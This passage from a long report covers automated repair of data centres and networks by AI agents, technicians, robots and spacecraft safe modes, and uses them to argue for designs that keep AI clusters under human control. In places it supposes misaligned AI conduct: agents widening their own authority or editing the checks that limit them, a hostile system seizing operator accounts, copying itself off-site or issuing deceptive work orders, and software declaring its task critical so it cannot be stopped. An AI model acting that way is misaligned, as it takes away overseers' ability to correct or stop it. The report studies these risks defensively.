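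Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts at a task and learns from the results, needs a different kind of monitor. Some machines sit idle while the model waits for an outside tool, and a monitor designed for ordinary training would flag this as a fault. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that monitors the generating and learning machines separately and restarts only the part that failed. In a 256-GPU test with deliberately frequent failures, the system kept effective training time above 80%, compared with 60% for ByteRobust.

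None of these systems repairs a broken chip. If the hardware needs repair, Leto falls back on an ordinary saved state, and the job continues on other machines.

### Agents that run networks

ByteRobust follows a procedure that engineers wrote. Newer designs for running networks and cloud services leave some of the choices to AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loop of eight stages: detect, triage, diagnose, plan, approve, remediate, verify and learn. The paper describes a small demonstration program but no deployment.

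In this design, fixed rules handle familiar faults and the agents handle only the rest. An agent may choose only from a list of remedies written by people. If none fits, it must pass the case and its findings to an engineer. The approval stage sorts the remedies by risk. In an example policy, the software may retry a failed task five times a day without asking. To refill missing data, it needs one person's approval and at least 80% confidence in its diagnosis. It may recommend changes to a database's structure, but only a person may make them.

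Eshun and colleagues warn that when the agent is usually right, people start to approve its requests without checking them. You can't detect this from the approver's accuracy, because if the agent is right 98% of the time, someone who approves everything will be too. They propose that people audit a sample of the diagnoses and review some of the actions that went through automatically.

Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes agents that already work on a large cloud provider's network. Malik works on networking at Microsoft Azure. One agent takes in the incident, a second plans the remedy, a third carries it out and a fourth checks the result. How much they may do depends on their level of autonomy:

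| Level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, advisory | Suggest an action | Carry it out |
| 1, supervised | Act after approval | Approve each action |
| 2, monitored | Act alone | Review the action afterwards |
| 3, autonomous | Act alone in approved categories | Set the categories and audit |
| 4, self-improving | Also refine its own procedures | Set policy and audit |

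An agent moves up a level if it performs well enough for long enough on several measures, including its success rate and how often people override it. If its failures in one category of incident pass a threshold, it automatically drops to a lower level for that category.

The override rate is a risky basis for giving an agent more authority, because it falls both when the agent improves and when reviewers stop paying attention. An owner could guard against this by adding some deliberately wrong proposals to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

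### What the deployment data show

A companion paper, Malik's *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026), reports that the network had over 12 million devices and about 3,000 incidents a day. Common incidents had taken an average of 10.2 hours to resolve, and the agents cut this to 5 minutes. They resolved 96.6% of "qualified" incidents without human help. In six months the number of incident categories open to them grew from 12 to 47, and on-call engineers got back 40% of their time.

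The 96.6% covers only qualified incidents, the kinds that people had already allowed the agents to handle. If, for example, half of the 3,000 daily incidents qualified, the agents would resolve about 1,450 and people would handle the other 1,550, including most of the unusual ones. Malik also reports that the agents acted when no action was needed in less than 5% of cases. At that volume, 5% would be about 75 unnecessary repairs a day.

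According to Malik, the agents caused no incident in the two most serious classes. That is encouraging, but serious incidents are rare and the record is short. A system that causes none in six months could still average as many as one every two months, at 95% confidence.

In *From Automated to Autonomous*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on three kinds of fault in the core of a 5G phone network. When a node that manages phones' access became unreachable, repair took 36 minutes by hand, 17 with a fixed script and 5 with the agents. For a capacity alarm, the time fell only from 21 minutes to 12, because the remedy itself took ten minutes. In an emergency, the agents skip their slower planning stage and go straight to a prepared remedy, so a gate only in that stage would miss the most urgent actions.

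### Can rollback replace approval?

Malik's companion paper claims that at the most advanced stage of automation, people become auditors and policy setters, and safety comes from "architectural constraints, not human oversight". These constraints include a cap on how many devices one action can affect, limits on how often the agents can act, and automatic rollback if a repair goes wrong.

Agents can reasonably make many network repairs without asking. If an agent changes the settings on one router that has a working backup, the software can save the old settings first, check the result and restore them within minutes if needed, so having a tired engineer approve the change at 3 a.m. would add little.

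It works less well for actions that nobody can take back. Malik's architecture paper requires every action to be reversible, but it also has a risk class called "destructive". The two fit together only if the agents may never take an action in that class. Several kinds of action belong there even when the command looks harmless:

- deleting data or logs that have no separate copy
- sending a password or a customer's records outside the site
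- interrupting a service that people depend on, since restoring it doesn't give them back the lost hours
- running equipment in a way that damages it
- breaking the connection that the rollback command would have to use

The last kind is easy to overlook because each device's settings may be reversible. In October 2025, for example, automation at Amazon Web Services left address records in a state it couldn't correct, and engineers had to intervene.

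Rollback also needs a trigger. Malik's software reverses a repair if a check fails or the network's health gets worse. A wrong repair that passes the check stays in place, so a designer has to ask what the check would miss, as well as whether the old settings are on file.

One of the 5G tests shows how this could happen. An agent found that a node was limited to 100 connections, when past experience suggested 1,000, and raised the limit. That was the right repair in the test, but an operator may set a low limit deliberately to restrict a misbehaving service. Raising that limit would clear the alarm, and the system would pass every health check, so nothing would prompt a rollback.

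The constraints on what an AI agent may do need the firmest protection. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) examines AI agents in the pipelines that test and release software. It distinguishes data-plane authority, such as writing a patch or rerunning a test, from control-plane authority, which covers approval gates, release policies and rollback thresholds. None of the systems it examines lets an agent change the control plane without human approval.

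Malik's level 4 comes close to that boundary, since an agent that refines its own procedures may alter the checks that limit it. Barnes and colleagues worry that agents will gradually gain permissions that each look reasonable but together shift control away from people. Malik calls a similar failure "authority creep". Barnes and colleagues also point out that, because agents read logs, an attacker could plant a log message that steers the repair.

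A repair system with limited authority and the ability to roll back changes can act without human approval when a change is small, a check would reveal the likely mistakes, and the old state can be fully restored by a route that the change can't break. Other actions need human approval, and so does any change to these conditions.

### Technicians and robots

Software increasingly diagnoses hardware faults, while a person carries out the repair. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run for six months on more than 50 of Google's AI clusters. When monitoring detects a problem, it takes the machine out of service for many hours of tests. HardwareDx then works out which of more than 100 replaceable parts is faulty and tells a technician what to do. Typically, the technician first unplugs the part and plugs it back in, then replaces it if that fails. The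 machine goes back for more tests, and after too many failed rounds the case goes to an expert.

Google compared HardwareDx with its older rule-based system by randomly assigning machines to one or the other. HardwareDx cut average repair time by 18.3% on machines with NVIDIA's H100 GPUs and by 16.1% on machines with a new type of TPU, Google's own chip. The H100 figure is rough, with a standard error of 7.6 percentage points. HardwareDx could diagnose 93.9% of cases on the established H100 machines and 82.8% on the new TPU machines, and people still had to diagnose the rest.

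The technician here can oversee very little, because HardwareDx chooses the action and the technician sees only one machine and one instruction at a time. A good technician may provide a useful check by noticing a scorched connector or refusing to pull a live part. But someone who swaps parts from a work list all day cannot tell whether the list as a whole makes sense.

Robots may soon do some of this manual work. In *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), Abdullahi reports that Meta is testing robots that swap cables and restart servers. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* says that Meta is trying several models at different campuses, and that one worker fears they could take over 80% of the work. The reports rest partly on whistleblowers who spoke to Wired, according to Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* (2026). The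 tasks are simple, but restarting a server involves stopping it, so whoever controls the robots can physically turn machines on and off.

A site can also postpone a repair by leaving the failed machine where it is, a practice called fail-in-place. ByteRobust does this while an evicted machine waits for attention. For a job on 1,024 machines, ByteDance keeps four spares ready, enough to cover simultaneous failures 99% of the time. That calculation assumes that machines fail independently, but one broken network switch can take out 32 at once. The site also eventually runs out of spares unless somebody repairs the failed machines or brings new ones.

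### Data centres in orbit

An orbital data centre would have to rely on robots and spares because nobody could walk in to repair it. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) works out what maintenance would involve for a one-megawatt cluster with ten active units, one spare unit and 200 replaceable computing cartridges. Orbital data centres of this size are still proposals, and the figures are design assumptions.

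Robots would carry out about 400 operations a year. Only about 70 of these would deal with failed or worn-out parts, and the rest would replace working equipment with newer models. A fail-in-place design, with no servicing, would have to throw away whole units to upgrade its equipment. Replacing every unit every four years would mean launching 12.5 tonnes a year, ten times as much as replacing only the cartridges.

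Turyshev divides the work by how predictable it is. Software would monitor the equipment, move computing jobs away from faults and install routine updates. Robots would swap standard parts, and people on the ground would guide them remotely when the part was a pump or battery. Several robots would try to fix a jammed connector or a leak of unknown origin, and astronauts would take over if they failed. Local hardware would have to cut a cartridge's power within seconds if its coolant stopped, because the cartridge would heat up by about 0.4°C a second and use up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute.

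Robots in space haven't yet shown that they can do this job. They have replaced batteries and cameras on the International Space Station under remote control, but they haven't swapped cartridges by themselves hundreds of times a year or repaired a broken repair robot. Even if 99% of operations succeeded, a one-megawatt cluster would have four unresolved cases a year and a gigawatt cluster would have 4,000. Turyshev's examples test assumptions about workload and cost and are not forecasts. In them, emergency visits by people become worthwhile at tens of megawatts, and resident staff at several hundred megawatts or more.

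The design also divides control in a way that would suit a data centre on the ground. Customers' software would have no access to the robots, the high-voltage switches or the main security keys. Two people or two authorities would have to agree before a unit could be taken out of orbit, power cut broadly or the whole cluster's basic software changed. Requiring two approvals for power cuts would guard against a rogue operator, but it would also slow a justified shutdown.

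### Technicians as a check on AI

Any AI system that runs in a data centre depends on people to replace hardware as it breaks, and this gives people leverage over the system. An AI system that turned against its operators might take over their accounts, but it couldn't use them to fit a new power supply. If the technicians stayed away, the site would slowly lose capacity, so the system would have a reason to keep people willing to help.

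The strength of this check depends on how long a site could run without technicians. No measured figure is available, but failure rates allow a rough estimate. The illustrative table assumes that each failure permanently disables one eight-GPU machine and that the remaining machines keep failing at the same rate.

| Failure rate | Machines lost per week | Time to lose 10% | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
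| Evictions in ByteDance's three-month job | 0.9% | 11 weeks | 17 months |
| One failure every 15–18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, cited by Wen and colleagues | 5% | 2 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Over 3,000 interruptions a week on 100,000 GPUs, cited by Chen and colleagues | 24% | 3 days | 3 weeks |

The lower two rows are probably too pessimistic, because many interruptions leave the hardware intact. Over a fifth of the failures in ByteDance's large jobs needed only a restart. But the estimate leaves out the building's own equipment, and a few failed pumps could shut down a hall full of working machines long before the chips wore out.

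Even the shorter times are a problem for the argument. A system that could do serious harm within hours wouldn't be held back by a shortage of parts three weeks later. A training job may stall when one machine fails, but a finished model can run on a small fraction of the cluster, and the software could keep the rest as spares. A model that had copied itself elsewhere could keep running even if the whole site failed.

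The technicians would also have to know that something was wrong. They already follow software-generated work orders that specify which part to replace, and an order from a compromised system would look like any other. Some might keep working after a warning because they doubted it or because somebody was paying them. Stopping their work would also hurt the owner's customers, so managers would hesitate to order it on weak evidence. It would also leave the sensors and switches that people needed to regain control without maintenance.

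Dependence on technicians is more useful for limiting how long a system could keep running against its owner's wishes than for stopping it. It is still useful because no software change can remove it. Robots can gradually replace the technicians, though, and an owner who automates the last manual task to save money may not notice that this removes a safeguard. To keep the safeguard, the owner could leave a few essential jobs to people, such as bringing in spare parts and servicing the cooling pumps. The robots that do the rest should be controlled by a system that the AI models on the site can't access.

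## Designing a safe mode and deciding who may end it

A repair program that has no repairs left to try usually puts the system into safe mode. A designer has to decide what starts safe mode, what keeps running during it and who may end it. The last decision matters most for human oversight, because whoever can end safe mode decides when the facility resumes normal operation.

### Entering safe mode

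Spacecraft don't enter safe mode for every fault. On Cassini, Morgan explains, software could correct milder faults while the probe carried on with its planned commands. More serious faults lead to safe mode. Either the spacecraft's central fault protection or the protection inside one subsystem, such as power or radio, can start safe mode.

Safe mode can also be a step in a planned operation. BepiColombo, a probe sent to Mercury by the European Space Agency (ESA) and its Japanese counterpart, released its transfer module on 3 September 2026. ESA's *BepiColombo begins Mercury arrival with MTM separation success* describes how the remaining craft entered safe mode, adjusted the direction it faced and reconfigured itself before reporting to Earth. Controllers 200 million kilometres away waited nearly two hours for confirmation.

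On entry, the software cancels the stored command sequence, a timetable of instructions that covered eight to ten weeks on Cassini. It also switches off the instruments and any other equipment the craft can do without. The rest stays on:

| What stays on | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Power supply | Produce more than the craft uses, so that the batteries stay charged |
| Attitude control | Keep the solar panels, radiators and antenna facing the right way |
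| Temperature control | Keep every part within its limits in that attitude |
| Receiver | Let commands in |
| Transmitter | Send a continuous stream of engineering data |
| Diagnostic memory | Keep a record from before, during and after the fault response |

These functions depend on one another. If the panels face away from the Sun, the batteries run down, and then the radio and attitude control fail too.

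When a spacecraft can't do everything, JPL puts the safety of the hardware first, receiving commands second and sending data third. Operators may therefore stop getting data from the craft while they can still command it. This order makes sense because even without data, operators can command the craft to turn a transmitter back on, but receiving data wouldn't let them make the craft accept commands again.

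The data must show at least the spacecraft's configuration, which monitors and responses are enabled, and which responses have run. JPL also wants the output of every monitor, including disabled ones, so operators can see a warning even if they have stopped the software from acting on it.

In safe mode the radio link is often slow because the spacecraft switches to a low-gain antenna, whose wide beam tolerates inaccurate pointing but carries little data. Cassini's link ran at 5 bits per second, or about one page of text (2,250 characters) an hour. In 2003 engineers added an automatic switch to the large antenna, which raised the rate to nearly 380 pages an hour, though Cassini still started with the low-gain antenna.

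JPL typically requires a spacecraft's safe state to last two weeks, so it can't rely on anything that would run out sooner. If the battery loses a net 10% of its full charge each day, the spacecraft will seem fine on the first day but have no power by the tenth.

### Why a person should end it

Under JPL's exit rule, fault protection should not by itself resume a non-critical sequence it has cancelled. Cassini's six entries into safe mode up to 2010 show why. Morgan gives the dates and causes, and the last column is inferred from them.

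| Date | Cause | Was the cause still there after entry? |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March 1998 | The backup star tracker was out of line with the main one | Yes |
| 11 January 1999 | A setting in the attitude control software was too sensitive | Yes |
| 10 May 2001 | Operators left a telemetry mode out of the sequence for one computer, and the other computer reset | Yes, in the sequence |
| 12 May 2003 | Operators left a pointing direction out of the sequence | Yes, in the sequence |
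| 11 September 2007 | A cosmic ray turned off a radio amplifier | No |
| 2 November 2010 | A cosmic ray corrupted a command | No |

In four of the six cases, the cause was still there. If Cassini had resumed its own sequence in May 2003, the instructions would still have been missing the same pointing direction.

An automatic restart would probably have worked after the two cosmic-ray hits and saved some observing time. But the software could not reliably distinguish these cases from the other four. Safe mode exists partly for faults that nobody anticipated, and anyone writing a rule for resuming automatically would have to anticipate them.

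Cassini's engineers followed a written recovery procedure. They used telemetry to confirm the probe's state, identified which protection had acted and brought in specialists on the affected subsystems. The procedure saved time, but they still had to find the cause and fix it before they restarted the sequence.

### Parker Solar Probe's way back

The exit rule is harder to apply when people are often out of reach, as they are when Parker Solar Probe passes close to the Sun. Jones and colleagues describe a design with three levels of normal operation and three safe modes. If a fault affects only one subsystem, the probe stays in operation and can keep taking measurements.

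Safe mode is for the nine critical conditions, which persist, may come from more than one subsystem and threaten the mission immediately:

| Safe mode | Conditions that start it |
|---|---|
| Solar array | Low battery; part too hot; part too cold; too little solar flux; too much solar flux; sunlight reaching past the heat shield; wrong attitude in the outer part of the orbit |
| Standby | A processor that restarts too often |
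| Earth acquisition | Expiry of the command-loss timer, a countdown that each human command resets |

One safe mode covers seven of the conditions, presumably because the angle of the solar arrays affects both the power the probe collects and the heat it absorbs. A different response is needed when the probe stops receiving signals from Earth, because it may have to find Earth with its antenna even if its batteries are full.

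The probe can move between levels and modes by itself, but it appears to need a person to return it to full operation. One transition in the mode diagram requires full guidance and control, a nominal battery charge and a command from the ground. Other labels suggest that the probe can leave the solar-array mode by itself once its measurements pass set thresholds.

Requiring all three conditions also prevents an impatient controller from returning the probe to full operation while its battery is low. Designers of infrastructure on Earth could copy this by having instruments confirm that a restart is physically safe and a person decide whether to restart.

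The diagram also seems to cover a probe that is still trying to contact Earth when its distance from the Sun falls below a quarter of Earth's. The probe apparently suspends the attempt during the close pass and resumes it on the way out if the problem remains. A facility that has to deal with a more urgent danger should likewise keep a record that it still needs human attention.

### When finishing takes priority

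During a critical event, JPL reverses its usual priorities and puts completing the task ahead of the spacecraft's safety. If a probe stopped halfway through firing its engine to enter orbit and waited two weeks for people to recover it, it might still be in working order, but it would already have flown past the planet.

Fault protection still runs during the event, but its purpose is to complete the sequence. Engineers may disable some monitors or responses until the event is over so that a false alarm can't interrupt it.

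BepiColombo's arrival at Mercury on 21 November 2026 shows another way to reduce the danger of an interruption. *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the thrusters were supposed to burn for 37 minutes but achieved only about 77% of the planned change in velocity. When the signal returned after a scheduled loss of contact, controllers found the craft in safe mode. ESA's *Latest updates* (2026) attributes the short burn to a software glitch.

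Mercury still captured the probe, but into a 75-hour orbit instead of the planned 58-hour one. ESA adapted the later manoeuvres without adding any burns. The probe had approached more slowly than most planetary missions do, and ESA had designed the sequence to tolerate unexpected events. When designers can make a task tolerate interruption, as ESA did, they have less need to let it override safe mode.

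During a critical event, the system may keep working through faults that would normally stop it, which weakens human oversight. For a distant spacecraft the loss is often small, since a command from Earth would arrive too late anyway. People at a data centre can intervene within seconds, so the same exception there would take away control they could otherwise use.

If the software could declare its own task critical, it could exempt itself from being stopped, so people should list the critical events in advance and set a time limit after which the ordinary rules return. Parker's designers listed only one critical event, which began when the probe separated from its rocket. The probe then had to stop tumbling, unfold its solar arrays and start its cooling system before the battery ran low.

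### Safe modes that lost their spacecraft

Safe mode can destroy a healthy spacecraft, as happened to Mars Global Surveyor after ten years of operation. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by an internal board, traces the loss to a minor correction. In September 2005 operators updated an antenna direction in two redundant control systems, using slightly different precision in each. The difference was harmless, but in June 2006 the team tried to make the two copies match and wrote the new data to the wrong memory addresses.

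This removed the limits on how far the solar arrays could turn. It also corrupted the direction in which the main antenna would point in contingency mode, the craft's version of safe mode. Neither error had any visible effect for five months.

On 2 November 2006 a routine command drove one solar array against its mechanical stop. The software wrongly classified the array as stuck and turned the spacecraft to an attitude that exposed one of its two batteries to the Sun. The battery overheated. The power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and cut off the charging current, and the other battery couldn't support the spacecraft alone. Controllers couldn't see any of this because the antenna was pointing away from Earth. Both batteries were probably flat within 12 hours.

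According to JPL, the programmed response did not make sure the new attitude was thermally safe. It could have checked the battery's temperature after the turn and tried another attitude if the temperature kept rising. The board's recommendations included assessing other missions' contingency modes for overheating and reviewing unusual changes to stored data more thoroughly.

Lunar Trailblazer, a small NASA probe that was meant to map water on the Moon, failed much sooner. It launched on 26 February 2025 and lost contact the next day. Michigan Public (2026) puts the mission's cost at $72 million and says that NASA released the review board's findings after a freedom-of-information request. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) describes several faults that made one another worse:

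- The limit on an over-voltage monitor was too low, so it tripped four times when the voltage was normal.
- Safe mode pointed the solar arrays with a stored value that had the wrong sign, which turned them away from the Sun.
- The team corrected the pointing but not the copy in permanent memory, so every reset brought the error back.
- Safe mode and the over-voltage response had separate authority to act, and their commands collided.
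- The fault management software kept restarting the computer until it reached the limit on reboots.
- The radio came back from resets with the wrong settings.

For four hours, the team could detect the radio's signal but could not command the probe or receive its data. They had already prepared commands to turn the arrays and correct the faulty limits. When the radio finally started with the right settings, the battery gave out within five minutes.

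The board concluded that the team could have recovered from any one of the faults, given enough time. But the operators had no formal team for handling anomalies, and nobody was clearly in charge. Some people worked shifts of more than 24 hours. Before launch, a power specialist had worked out the correct over-voltage limit, but it never reached the software. An end-to-end test of the array pointing with the final software should have caught the wrong sign, but the project never ran one.

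In both losses the alarm was false. Mars Global Surveyor's array could still turn, and Lunar Trailblazer's voltage was normal. A false entry into safe mode wastes time and also puts a working system through a rarely used procedure.

Rare use also hides mistakes. A wrong value in a setting that a spacecraft uses every day will probably cause trouble soon. Cassini entered safe mode only once every 2.2 years on average between its launch and November 2010, and at one point went more than four years without doing so. An error in data that only safe mode used could have gone unnoticed for that long.

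Entering safe mode also does not guarantee that a craft is safe. NASA lost contact with MAVEN, a Mars orbiter, on 6 December 2025, after it passed behind the planet with every subsystem apparently working. A recovered fragment of data indicated that it was in safe mode but spinning unusually fast. A review board concluded that the spin had caused the batteries to drain and that MAVEN could not be recovered. The underlying cause was still under investigation in June 2026, so safe mode may have worked as designed but not been enough to save the craft.

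Operators should therefore judge safety from measurements, such as a rising battery charge and steady temperatures, not from a "safe mode" status message. They may also have little time to check. In November 2026 Starfish Space, an American startup, lost contact with a spacecraft meant to inspect dead satellites. In *Starfish Space loses contact with its Otter spacecraft, ending satellite inspection mission*, Boyle (2026) attributes the early end of the $15 million mission to a glitch in the fault protection system.

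### Protecting safe mode without preserving its mistakes

Safe-mode software needs protected memory because the system relies on safe mode when its other software has failed or been changed by an attacker. If a failing program can overwrite the safe-mode software, the system may have nothing reliable to fall back on.

The Aerospace Corporation, an American non-profit that advises on space programmes, has written requirements for a "cyber-safe mode". The spacecraft must load this mode from a trusted copy, called a "gold" image, after verifying the copy's origin and integrity. The software and settings must be stored in memory with hardware-based controls, and nobody may be able to modify them.

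JPL's 1995 guide, by contrast, recommends keeping monitors and responses in reprogrammable memory as far as possible and making limits adjustable from the ground, so that engineers can correct a bad assumption during the mission. If Lunar Trailblazer's sign error had been in unmodifiable memory, no team could have corrected it.

A designer can protect safe mode from the facility's own software and still let people adjust it by splitting it into two parts. A small core, which does only what the system needs to survive and accept commands, goes into memory that nothing can change. Engineers must test that core end to end on the final equipment, because they can't correct mistakes in it later. The adjustable limits and settings go into a second store that only people can change, through a path that the facility's software can't use. At a site on Earth, a technician might have to hold down a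 physical switch during the change.

Mars Global Surveyor's own operators sent the command that damaged it, so protection against unauthorized changes would not have saved it. A second person therefore also needs to check each change, and should read back both the new value and the contents of the adjacent addresses. They should read these from the permanent copy, because a reset will restore that copy.

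The Aerospace Corporation also requires encryption and authentication to stay on during safe mode. Authentication checks that a command comes from an authorized sender. Without these protections, an attacker could trigger safe mode to get past the normal security. However, Lunar Trailblazer's operators didn't fully understand how authentication worked in safe mode, so they were unsure which commands the probe had received. People who may have to use these controls in an emergency need to practise with them first.

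### A safe mode for an AI cluster

An AI cluster needs a safe mode that stops its models from acting and leaves people in control of the site. The design below is an inference from the spacecraft record, not an established standard.

| Function | In safe mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling and its power supply | On | The equipment still gives off heat |
| Logging | On, with copies in storage that the cluster can't alter | People need a reliable record of the cause |
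| Saved state | Kept, but read-only | Work can resume later, and investigators can examine it |
| Command channel | On | People need it to inspect the site and give orders |
| Model output | Off | A faulty or hostile model could do harm through its answers |
| Outside access, including tools and passwords | Off | Models and agents could otherwise act on other systems |
| Automatic job restarts | Off | Repair software could otherwise undo the stop |
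| AI repair agents | Off, with fixed rules protecting power and cooling | An agent may have caused the problem |

JPL's priorities need some adjustment for a data centre. JPL puts a spacecraft's hardware first because nobody can replace it, and a dead spacecraft can't receive commands. A data centre's owner can buy more chips but can't recall a stolen file or undo an attack on someone else's network. The safe mode should therefore protect people on site first, then cut outside access, then keep the command channel open, and then save the current job.

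The software should first block outside connections, then stop model output, and then save the job if it can do so quickly. Saving the job before disconnecting it would leave a misbehaving model online during the save. If the cluster already saves its state every 30 minutes, skipping the final save loses at most half an hour of work.

Anyone on duty should be able to start safe mode without getting approval. It should also start automatically if repeated repairs fail, the logs stop, someone changes a protected setting without permission, or the site loses contact with its overseers. Starting safe mode unnecessarily wastes computing time, but that is better than having people hesitate while a real problem grows.

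A single controller should be in charge of the switch to safe mode. A cluster may have one program that schedules jobs, another that repairs the network and a third that runs the building. Each has its own emergency responses, which could interfere with one another as Lunar Trailblazer's two safing systems did. For instance, the building controller might slow the pumps because the chips are idle, just as the scheduler restarts a job on those chips.

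The controller has to record a stop order somewhere that survives a restart. Lunar Trailblazer lost a good correction whenever it reset, and a cluster could lose a stop order the same way if it held the order only in working memory. The order should be latched outside the cluster, and every program that can start a job should have to check the latch first. A program that can't read the latch should leave the job stopped.

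Safe mode must last until the right people can diagnose and fix the problem. That may be easy on grid power, but during a power cut the fuel supply limits how long safe mode can run. Suppose a site's generators have enough fuel for 24 hours at full load and safe mode cuts power consumption to a fifth. If fuel use falls in proportion, the fuel lasts five days. Storage for logs can also run out. If the logs grow by two terabytes a day and the site has 20 terabytes free, it must add space or move the logs within ten days.

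### Ending safe mode at a cluster

A named person should decide when to end safe mode, with a named deputy on every shift. Lunar Trailblazer's team shows how badly a recovery can go when nobody is clearly in charge. The person who decides shouldn't be a manager whose deadline depends on a quick restart, and must have the authority to leave the cluster idle even when customers complain.

Before releasing the latch, that person should:

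1. Confirm from independent measurements that the cooling, power and logs are in order.
2. Establish the cause, or write down what remains unknown and why a restart is still acceptable.
3. Correct the permanent settings and restart one isolated machine to make sure that the correction survives.
4. Choose which jobs may resume, instead of releasing the whole queue.

The cluster can then return in stages. Jobs might first run without outside access while people watch the results. Staff could receive model output next, and after that the cluster could resume serving customers and regain any tools the models need. Automatic restarts should stay off until the jobs have run normally for some time, so that a person will see the fault if it recurs.

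These checks take time, which costs the owner money. A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 GPUs, each earning $2 per hour, loses $20,000 for every hour it is idle. If it enters safe mode by mistake once a month and stays idle for eight hours overnight, the annual loss is $1.92 million. An engineer on site who could end safe mode properly within an hour would cut that loss to $240,000. Round-the-clock cover might take five engineers at $250,000 each, or $1.25 million a year, so the owner would still save $430,000 a year.

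On these figures, having a qualified person on duty overnight is cheaper than waiting until morning. Letting the software end safe mode would be cheaper still, but only until it restarted the system with a fault it hadn't correctly diagnosed. The owner can also save money without weakening the exit rule by finding out what causes false entries into safe mode and correcting the monitors.

Critical events at a cluster should be rare and short. Switching the building from one power supply to another may qualify, because stopping halfway could damage equipment. The last few seconds of writing to a database may also qualify. A training run doesn't qualify, even if it has cost hundreds of millions of dollars, because it can resume from its saved state. A promise to deliver the model by Friday doesn't make the run critical either.

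### Services that can't safely pause

Some services cannot be paused safely because people may come to harm as soon as the service stops. Stopping may then be more dangerous than carrying on. For example, a hospital might use an AI model to decide which emergency scans a doctor should read first. If the model stops without warning, an urgent scan may sit in the queue.

Critical events are supposed to end. Orbit insertion, for example, takes minutes or hours. A hospital needs its service every day, so if the owner treated that service as a critical event, the exemption would be permanent and nobody could ever put that part of the cluster into safe mode.

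A better approach is to give the hospital a backup. Doctors could read the scans in order of arrival, with a nurse flagging urgent patients, or simpler software could sort them by fixed rules. Switching to the backup must take less time than the hospital can safely go without the service. If the hospital can manage for 20 minutes and the backup takes an hour to start, the backup has to be running already.

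The backup also has to be independent. A second copy of the same model in another building protects against a power cut but not against a flaw in the model. If people stopped the first copy because they no longer trusted its answers, they have little reason to trust the second.

Where no good substitute exists, the owner could keep a restricted version of the service running, much as Parker's operational levels let it keep measuring with a faulty subsystem. The model might continue to rank scans for the hospital but lose its internet access, its tools and its connections to other customers. A doctor would check every urgent case. This compromise would be reasonable if the fault were in the network or the job scheduler. It would be much riskier if the model itself might be at fault, because a wrong ranking could still hurt a patient.

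Before the service starts, the hospital and the cluster's owner should agree on how long it can be off, what replaces it and who decides when running it is riskier than stopping it. The hospital should also practise working without it, since staff who have relied on a model for years may no longer be able to do the job quickly by hand. If the hospital can't cope with a planned one-hour outage on a quiet afternoon, the owner shouldn't connect the hospital to a cluster that people may have to stop at any time.

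## Keeping a command channel the automation cannot close

People can hold a cluster in safe mode, or release it, only while their commands reach it. Under JPL's 1995 guide, a spacecraft in safe mode may put hardware safety ahead of receiving commands, which travel by uplink, but only for a time: "Ultimately, uplink must be provided for in the long term." A probe may therefore turn its antenna away from Earth for a while to cool an overheating part, but it may not stay permanently in a safe position where commands cannot reach it.

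The guide also requires that a spare unit be able to take over without a command from the ground. If the working receiver fails, for example, it cannot pick up a command to switch on the spare. JPL had seen many supposedly redundant systems fail to switch to the backup path when the main one stopped working. An emergency link to a data centre has the same flaw if somebody must first enable it through the normal network.

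### Cassini's response to silence

Cassini had a command-loss timer, the countdown that each human command resets. If it ran out after several days of silence, the software went through a series of steps that Morgan sets out:

1. Switch to the spare oscillator in the radio system, enter safe mode and wait 15 hours.
2. Swap some of the radio equipment and wait five to seven hours, then repeat with other units.
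3. After about 5 days and 20 hours, change to the spare computer and start again from there.
4. Continue until a command arrives, then stop, reset the timer and keep the configuration that worked.

Each wait lasts at least two round trips of a radio signal, to give people time to act. One round trip is enough for engineers to notice a change and get a command back to the probe, and the second gives them time to think or try again. The first wait is longer because the cause may not be broken equipment on the probe. An antenna on Earth may have failed, the probe may be pointing the wrong way, or an operator may have turned off a radio by mistake. Safe mode corrects some of these problems without swapping hardware.

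The whole cycle takes about 140 hours. After the first wait, 125 hours remain, enough for about 18 swaps at seven hours each or 25 at five hours each. If Cassini had two each of its transponders, amplifiers and telemetry units, these and its three antennas would give 24 possible combinations. One cycle would therefore be long enough to try most or all of them before the computer changed.

Most automatic repairs need a limit on retries, after which the machine hands the problem to a person. This one has no limit because the fault is a loss of contact with the people who would take over. Because the order is fixed, engineers on the ground who know when their last command got through can work out which equipment the probe should be using at any hour and send commands to suit it.

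### How the Voyagers lost contact

Voyager 1 switched to its weaker transmitter in several steps in October 2024. On 16 October the team sent a command to turn on a heater, which triggered the fault protection even though the probe should have had enough power. Two days later, according to NASA, the antennas on Earth couldn't find the probe's signal. Engineers guessed correctly that the software had lowered the data rate to save power, which changed the signal, and they found it the same day.

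On 19 October the signal seemed to stop altogether. The team suspected that Voyager 1's fault protection had acted twice more and switched to a weaker transmitter, which the spacecraft had not used to contact Earth since 1981. Nobody was certain that the antennas could detect its signal from 24 billion kilometres away, but they did.

The probe had lost much of its ability to send data but could still receive commands. JPL prefers to lose the first ability before the second. On 22 October the team sent a command to confirm that the old transmitter was operating, and chose not to risk turning the main one back on before finding out why it had shut off.

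Engineers could look for the right signal because they knew what the fault protection might do. Data centre operators likewise need a list of every backup link the automation may switch to, in the order it would try them, with each link's address. They should keep a copy outside the site's own network.

NASA's *Mission Update* (2023) explains that planned commands sent to Voyager 2 on 21 July 2023 inadvertently pointed its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. This human mistake cut the link in both directions, and the automatic reset was not due until 15 October, 86 days later.

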